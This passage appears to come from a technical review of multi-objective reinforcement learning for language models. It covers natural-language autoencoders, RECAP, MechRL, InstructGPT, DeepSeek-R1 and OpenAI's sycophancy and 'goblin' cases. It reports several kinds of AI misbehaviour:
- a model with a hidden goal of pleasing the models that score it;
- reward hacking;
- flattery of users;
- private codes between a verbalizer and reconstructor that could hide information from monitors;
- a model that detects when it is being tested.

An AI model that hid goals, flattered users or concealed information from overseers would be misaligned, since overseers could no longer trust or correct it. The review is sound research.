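Some rivals described other conversations. Others were copies of the original description in which a separate model had falsified one, two or four claims, for instance by changing "trademark" to "copyright". A third group had words swapped without regard to meaning. The table shows how often the original description beat its rivals and how much each change added to the reconstruction error, measured as an angle. The last row comes from a rewording test that did not compare the original against a set of rivals.

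| Change to the description | Original scored higher | Added error |
|---|---|---|
| Description of another conversation | 100% (320 of 320) | 23.86° |
| One claim falsified | 60% | 0.06° |
| One word swapped mechanically | 48–51% | 0.05° |
| Light paraphrase, all claims kept | | 1.78° |

The original description won between 56% and 64% of comparisons against versions with one, two or four false claims, where guessing would give 50%. For a single false claim, the 95% confidence interval is 47% to 73%, which includes chance. A true description in new words disturbed the reconstruction about thirty times as much as a false one that kept almost the same wording as the original.

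The test favours the NLA in one respect, because the judge was trained with the verbalizer and had access to the real activation. A human monitor has neither advantage. But the test could also make the NLA look worse than it is. Denamganaï assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true, and many of its details are probably false. If an edit changes a false "trademark" to a false "copyright", even a perfect judge of truth could only guess between them. If only a fifth of the edited claims were originally true, a perfect judge would have scored 60%, the same as the reconstructor.

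Dingeto's audit doesn't depend on that assumption, because it tests whether the reconstruction responds to a claim at all. Together, the two results make a reasonable case that single details barely affect the reward. However, both come from NLAs for one 7-billion-parameter model and concern claims about the text. Neither shows how well an NLA reports what a model plans or intends, which matters more for safety and is much harder to check.

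Denamganaï also describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner that tests the criticism during training. They warm-started one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary summaries and another on implausible claims. After reinforcement learning, the two reached almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second's. The reward evidently did little to correct the implausibility introduced by the second NLA's warm start.

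In the ordinary NLA, 21% of claims were plausible before reinforcement learning, and training reduced that share by almost two-thirds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, found that the rate of false claims stayed flat in the Claude models. The experiments used different models and measures, and Zhang and Turner's judge may have been unreliable. Still, a developer can't assume that an NLA will stay as truthful as the warm start made it.

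### False words that carry information

Dingeto found a more troubling pattern in small models trained on invented stories, where the exact truth was known. In one story, Mia goes to a forest with a compass. The verbalizer wrote that she was at a market with a mirror, and the description scored 0.94. Replacing "market" or "mirror" with another wrong word made the reconstruction worse, so the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code that relied on these particular errors.

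Such codes appeared in all five runs with ordinary training. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output, the share of coded words that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True words kept their effect, so the drop wasn't simply due to a worse reconstructor.

A paraphrase test could easily miss this kind of code. Rewriting "market" as "bazaar", or translating it into French, keeps the false claim and may keep the signal too. Changing the reconstructor is a more informative check. According to Denamganaï, Anurin did something similar with published NLAs by giving one model's descriptions to another model's reconstructor. The descriptions remained usable, but performance fell by roughly 20 to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Part of that gain may therefore depend on conventions shared between the describing model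 and its reconstructor, though two different models could also disagree for unrelated reasons.

The invented stories somewhat exaggerate the danger. Each detail had only 6 to 20 possible values, which makes a code easy to learn. Dingeto also trained the verbalizer by repeatedly selecting its best descriptions rather than by GRPO. Denamganaï looked for a private vocabulary in the published NLA and found little sign of one. A typical paraphrase by an outside model did only 2% as much damage as substituting a description of another activation. About one paraphrase in twenty did more than 25% as much, and nothing in the text showed which ones would.

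### Trusting themes over details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the false claims and advise readers to look for themes and to give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, gives similar advice and adds that the company tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

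The evidence supports this advice for claims about the text. General claims were true more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred over the last ten tokens of a passage were more likely to be true. The evidence also fits the criticism, because the reward protects the general meaning. Most of the false alternatives in the lineup test differed in the kind of detail that readers are advised to distrust.

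Repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because one verbalizer writes all the descriptions and can make the same mistake at every token. A recurring theme may also accurately summarise the conversation but tell the reader nothing beyond what is in the text. Denamganaï reports that Anurin found that published NLAs largely produce summaries of this kind.

The most useful themes concern the model's own processing, and readers can't check those against the text. In one case, when a tool returned a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, Claude Opus 4.6 reported the right one without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. A safety team needs to know which of these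 happened, and the theme of deception alone doesn't settle it. A separate method that traces how features influence the output confirmed that the model had relied on an answer it had worked out earlier.

Experiments do support some themes. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the team edited the NLA's description to refer to a mouse. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, so the description had captured something that influences what the model writes.

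The team also used NLAs to detect whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Signs of suspicion were more common in tests than in real use, and became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way without being a belief about being tested. The experiments show that the NLA detects something real, but they don't confirm that its description is accurate.

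### Training the target model instead

As a remedy, Dingeto rewarded the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on, using either GRPO or repeated selection of the best outputs. Both methods raised the score used in training, but neither improved the results of the separate audit. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences so that more of them counted toward the score.

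Dingeto therefore proposes changing the target. The method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers to the target during its own training. Each reads an activation and predicts something that the developer wants to keep readable, such as whether a certain word occurred recently. The target then minimises

language-modelling loss + w · classifier loss

This is another weighted sum, though it doesn't involve reinforcement learning. Preservation is again a question, because the target now has a second objective that could make it a worse language model.

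With the invented stories, the target's loss rose by only 0.001 nats, new verbalizers stated the chosen facts almost perfectly, and no private codes appeared. Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, a small open model, so that 64 chosen words would stay readable. Its loss rose by 0.010 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats.

A new verbalizer's claims about which words were in the text were true 44% of the time, compared with 6% for an ordinary version of Pythia. A newly trained classifier was much more reliable. Given one true and one false claim, it scored the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% for the ordinary model. For the chosen content, then, a developer would do better to check the verbalizer's claims with a classifier than to trust them as written.

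On words outside the chosen 64, the classifier did no better than one for the ordinary model, so the protection helps only if a developer knows in advance what will matter. The information a classifier can read may also have no effect on the model's behaviour. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen content, the behaviour hardly changed.

When Dingeto fine-tuned Pythia without the extra classifiers, most of RECAP's improvement disappeared within 250 steps. Applying the classifier loss every tenth step preserved much of the improvement. A company that used RECAP early on would therefore have to keep applying it during any later reinforcement learning.

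### Reading a target after fine-tuning

An NLA trained on one version of a target may also be able to read later versions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they see good transfer between fine-tuned versions, but they didn't study it carefully. They typically build the NLAs for Claude from a version of the model at the start of its reinforcement learning or soon after, and the results also seem to carry over to the pretrained model and to other branches. This is encouraging because the team uses these tools on real models, but they give no figures comparing FVE or false claims across versions.

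Simpler decoders can go out of date quickly. In Dingeto's small models, linear classifiers fell to near chance after 1,500 further steps of training on the target. The activations still contained the information, however. Dingeto recorded the activations of the old and new versions on the same texts, about 7,000 pairs, and fitted a linear map with an offset from one to the other. The map restored the classifiers' accuracy without new labels. These tiny models were trained by ordinary language modelling, not reinforcement learning, so they may have changed much faster than a finished model would. The frozen SAE described earlier held up far better over 250 steps of reinforcement learning.

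A map like this could also repair an NLA, but FVE alone wouldn't prove that the repair had worked, because a description can identify an activation from the new model in terms that suited the old one. A better test would be to give both versions the same texts, compare their rates of false claims, and then check whether edited descriptions still steer the new model as expected.

The developer also has to decide which version of the target model to copy when building the verbalizer. A copy of an early version may be unable to describe a habit that the target acquired later, but a copy of a later version will have learned the habit too, and may describe it based on its own training instead of the activation.

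This problem complicates one of the NLA's best results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an NLA for a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal of pleasing the models that score its answers. That version had learned of the scoring models' supposed biases from documents about a fictional Oxford study. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the study, even in response to general questions. The NLA's training data didn't include those documents, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model.

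Anthropic reports that automated auditors without access to the model's training data found the hidden goal 12 to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it. This improvement is useful wherever the NLA's information comes from, because the auditor wants to know what the model has learned. But it doesn't show that the goal was present in each activation the NLA described, or that an NLA built before the fine-tuning would have found the goal.

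Compute also limits these tools. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so a developer can't run one on every token while the target model is being trained by reinforcement learning. Spot checks on saved checkpoints are more realistic, but they depend on the decoder still working for each checkpoint.

### Other ways to balance the objectives

An NLA uses a single coefficient, β, to balance reconstruction against style. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses a sharper rule for a different interpretability task, which is to find the small part of a model's computation that produces a particular behaviour, called a *circuit*. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has about 32,000 connections between its components. For a behaviour such as completing "Bob gave a book to" with the right name, the software shortlists 3,000 connections, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning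 selects which of them to remove.

After each removal, the software measures fidelity as

f = 1 − KL / KL of the empty circuit

where the KL divergence compares the full model's next-word predictions with those of the remaining circuit. A perfect match scores 1, and a circuit with no connections scores 0. The value of a circuit with k of the K shortlisted connections is

Φ = w · (1 − k/K) − λ · max(0, τ − f)

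and the reward for a removal is the resulting change in Φ. The first term favours small circuits. The second applies only when fidelity drops below the floor τ, and λ is much larger than w, so the penalty is steep.

If w is 1, λ is 20 and τ is 0.90, removing 30 connections adds 0.01 to the value. A fall in fidelity from 0.95 to 0.91 subtracts nothing, but a fall from 0.90 to 0.89 subtracts 0.20. The penalty therefore strongly discourages the policy from going below the floor but does nothing to preserve fidelity above it. Like the constraints on safety and accuracy, it protects only the standard that the developer sets.

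Khadka trained one policy on twelve behaviours and tested it on seven others. On a simple logic problem, the policy found a circuit of 1,175 connections with a fidelity of 0.83. After brief further training, it found one of 290 connections with a fidelity of 0.92. Methods that search separately for each behaviour still find smaller circuits than the policy did, and with less computation.

MechRL avoids some of the NLA's problems because its policy is a small network that only chooses connections. The policy writes no prose that would need preserving, and GPT-2 never changes. MechRL's reward also depends on how GPT-2 behaves when parts of it are disabled, whereas an NLA's reward compares two vectors. But the result is a list of connections, and someone still has to work out what they do.

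A floor on FVE could also suit an NLA. Once FVE reached an acceptable level, further training could reward clear writing or claims that match the text, instead of sacrificing both for a slightly better reconstruction. The floor wouldn't make claims about the model's intentions easier to check, and the verbalizer might learn to game the new rewards, as it did in Dingeto's experiment.

Other decoders balance their objectives without reinforcement learning. *Predictive Concept Decoders*, a 2025 paper by Huang and co-authors, passes activations through a small set of learned concepts before a language model answers questions about them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that this forces the answers to depend on the concepts, which limits how much the answering model can make up. In the same year, Karvonen fine-tuned SAEs on reconstruction error plus a KL term, which compares the target's normal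 output with its output when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. This kind of term penalises the fault seen in the tool-calling crosscoders, whose reconstructions changed the model's behaviour. An SAE's feature strengths are numbers, so ordinary gradients can adjust them for both goals at once and training has no prose to damage, although the features' labels can still be wrong.

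## Developers' reports on models they released

Most of the experiments so far used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and rewards chosen for the study. Developers' reports describe larger models that people use, and users notice changes that no benchmark measures. But these reports rarely compare two runs that differ only in their rewards, so readers often have to rely on the developer's judgement of what went wrong.

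### InstructGPT and the pretraining mix

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. Contractors wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They also ranked the models' answers, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then maximised

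average of [r − β · log(π/π₀)] + γ · average of log π(text)

The first average covers the model's answers to customers' prompts, where r is the reward model's score and the rest of the bracket is the KL penalty. The second covers ordinary text from GPT-3's original training, so the model also keeps training on its original task. OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pieces of the original training text for every answer.

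This weighted objective has only one reward, so it is mainly evidence about preservation under a single reward. That reward did combine several goals, though. The contractors put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training, but OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

OpenAI's first reinforcement-learning runs did not include text from pretraining, and the model got worse at several standard tests. The table shows scores for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

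| Test | Examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with old text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
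| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| | Yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

When the prompt included worked examples, the old text recovered all of the loss on SQuAD and about three-quarters of it on DROP and translation. Without examples, it recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost on DROP. Part of that loss may be due to style. DROP compares the model's answer with a short reference, so a full sentence scores lower than a number alone, and worked examples show the model which form to use.

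These scores don't show how much of the damage came from reinforcement learning, because it didn't start from the imitation-only model in the table. That model was trained on the contractors' answers for 16 passes, while reinforcement learning started from a model trained for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in.

Strengthening the KL penalty did not fully restore the model's scores on SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model without the pretraining text and raised the penalty's coefficient, β, in steps to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. This significantly reduced the reward. Results were similar whether the penalty measured distance from the imitation-trained model or from GPT-3 itself.

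One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the training prompts, which were customers' requests, while the old text covers far more subjects. But the two remedies also differ in the direction of the KL divergence. Raising the average of log π on a body of text is equivalent to lowering KL(text ‖ π), the direction more sensitive to lost behaviour. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of direction from that of covering more subjects. Ouyang and colleagues credit the data, and the digit experiment described earlier offers some support, because both directions predicted forgetting almost equally well there.

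Adding the old text roughly doubled the training time but hardly changed how contractors rated the answers. It also brought back some behaviour that OpenAI wanted to remove, since a general pull towards the original model applies to unwanted habits as well as useful ones. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the smallest GPT-3 gave true answers 31% of the time originally, 55% after reinforcement learning and 30% when the old text was added. The largest model kept most of its improvement, scoring 28% originally, 76% after reinforcement learning and 71% with the old text.

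The protection also did not last under longer training. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the smallest model for twice as long, its scores on SQuAD and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

InstructGPT also learned to hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging from the contractors, whom they had told to reward humility.

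### DeepSeek-R1 and the language of its reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models trained on several rewards. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a base model with 671 billion parameters. It used two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning inside tags. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the AIME maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

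The reasoning of DeepSeek's model was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Neither reward took language into account, so a correct solution that switched languages halfway scored as well as one that didn't. DeepSeek suggests that the mixing may have come from the base model's training text, which was mostly Chinese and English. In a later test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency fell steadily during training unless it was rewarded, so reinforcement learning seems to have made the mixing more common.

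DeepSeek used a KL penalty with β at 0.001, but replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the model's drift from its original behaviour but did not limit how far it could eventually go. If each block of 400 steps doubled the odds of one answer relative to another, 26 blocks would multiply those odds by about 67 million.

For the second model, R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model to imitate a few thousand readable examples. The next stage of reinforcement learning added a reward for consistent language:

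language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency directly to the other rewards. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language stable and left maths scores about the same, but coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the drop because people prefer readable reasoning. The report doesn't include a matching comparison for R1 itself, so the drop may have been different at full size.

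Adding the reward directly also means that a wrong answer can earn points for its language. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, it still scores at least as well as an equally well-formatted wrong answer. But when every attempt at a problem fails, the scores may differ only because of language. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) found that in one phase of its training, 44–82% of all the reward went to wrong answers that earned credit for their language. The next phase gave that credit only to correct answers, as Liu and colleagues did for length.

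In R1's last stage, reasoning problems kept their accuracy and format rewards, while general requests used a learned reward for either helpfulness or safety, depending on the request. To limit the learned rewards' influence, DeepSeek introduced them and the general requests only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. Longer training on them could lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what people want. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell.

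DeepSeek tested the model before and after both stages of reinforcement learning. Few other large comparisons of this kind involve several rewards. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | Before first stage | After first stage | Before second stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Following format instructions (IF-Eval) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
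| Difficult open-ended requests (ArenaHard) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| Facts in English (SimpleQA) | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| Facts in Chinese (C-SimpleQA) | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Editing code (Aider) | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

The middle two columns differ because, between the stages, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it to imitate about 800,000 examples, many written by the first-stage model.

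Scores fell on two of the 20 tests in the full comparison in the first stage and on three in the second, none by more than four points. This is encouraging evidence that a large model can train on several rewards without losing much ability. However, many of the tests measure skills that DeepSeek was trying to improve, and all the tests are in English, Chinese, mathematics or code. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 may reason and reply in English when a user writes in another language, though the base model may be the cause.

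The large gains also show that the model's behaviour changed considerably. R1's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 62.1% to 87.6% in the second stage. DeepSeek wanted this change, but it might have been unwelcome to a customer whose product relied on the earlier model's style.

### Two models instead of one

Another way to handle competing goals is to train separate models. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two reinforcement-learning runs, one for a model that answers directly and one for a model that reasons at length first. Each run started from its own imitation-trained model and used its own set of problems. The two never shared parameters, so no single set had to serve both styles.

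They also rewarded only what a program could check, because noise from a learned reward model could dominate the training signal. DeepSeek avoided learned rewards on reasoning problems too, mainly because of reward hacking. Checkable rewards avoid the noise of a learned reward model, but they don't measure whether the trained model has become ruder or more long-winded. R1-Zero's language drifted even though its rewards were also checkable.

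### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The clearest public case of dominance in a product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines many reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. The update it discusses added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model uses memory, and included newer data.

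According to OpenAI, the changes in the update together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the model more flattering still. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights or an experiment that removed the new reward. The account is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much of the change in behaviour came from the new reward and how much from the rest of the update.

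OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. The covariance rule shows how such tests can mislead. In an invented example, flattery has a covariance of −0.020 with the main reward, so training discourages it, and two new changes each add 0.015. Either change alone brings the total to −0.005, and flattery still declines, but both together bring it to +0.010, and flattery grows. A developer therefore needs to test the combined reward as well as its parts.

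OpenAI did test the combined model before release, but its tests missed the problem for several reasons:

- Its automatic tests covered maths, coding, general chat and personality, and the results generally looked good, but no release test measured flattery.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also the source of the new reward. The trial could therefore share the reward's bias towards agreeable answers.
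- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users.

After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. Restoring the old model brings back all of its behaviour, including behaviour nobody tested, but the developer loses any improvements from the update.

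OpenAI then promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about personality, reliability or deception block a release even when the figures look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try models early. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Rewarding long-term satisfaction would address the cause more directly than a new test, but long-term satisfaction is harder to measure, and the new reward would have to be balanced against the others.

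### A verbal habit that spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less serious change that is easier to trace. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal habits and found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The models were using these creatures in metaphors.

The increase was larger in GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that much of it came from an optional personality called Nerdy. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

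One of OpenAI's rewards encouraged the Nerdy style. To test whether this reward was responsible for the creature words, OpenAI compared its scores for answers to the same task with and without them. The reward tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. This test is similar to the covariance check suggested earlier for untrained behaviours, but OpenAI ran it only after the habit had spread.

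OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. Yet during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. The closed form leaves out this kind of spread from one prompt to another.

Later training spread the habit further. OpenAI reuses some answers from reinforcement learning as examples for later models to imitate, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI also found similar habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

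OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered them out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its programming tool.

This is good evidence that a reward meant for one setting can affect others, since OpenAI tracked the words during training and identified the reward that favoured them. A second training run without that reward would have been stronger evidence. The case also differs from dominance, because the Nerdy reward didn't need to supply most of the training signal. Even a small reward could make mentions of goblins more common if no other reward discouraged them.

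### What users don't notice

In both ChatGPT cases, the unwanted behaviour was easy to see once many people used the model. Evidence from real products has an advantage here, because a small experiment would probably not detect a change in how often a model mentions goblins. But conspicuous changes are also more likely to enter the public record. If training damaged a model's answers in Welsh or its advice on an uncommon drug, few users would see enough examples to recognise a pattern, and the developer might never investigate.

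Published reward weights would help outsiders judge these cases but wouldn't be enough. DeepSeek disclosed that its accuracy and format rewards had equal weight, but each reward's influence also depended on how much it varied among the model's answers. Developers could also publish each reward's spread and its covariance with the total reward during training, which take almost no extra computation. DeepSeek has released R1's parameters, so anyone can test the finished model for losses of original behaviour that the company didn't look for. For the GPT-4o update, outsiders have only the conversations that users saved and OpenAI's account of the training.
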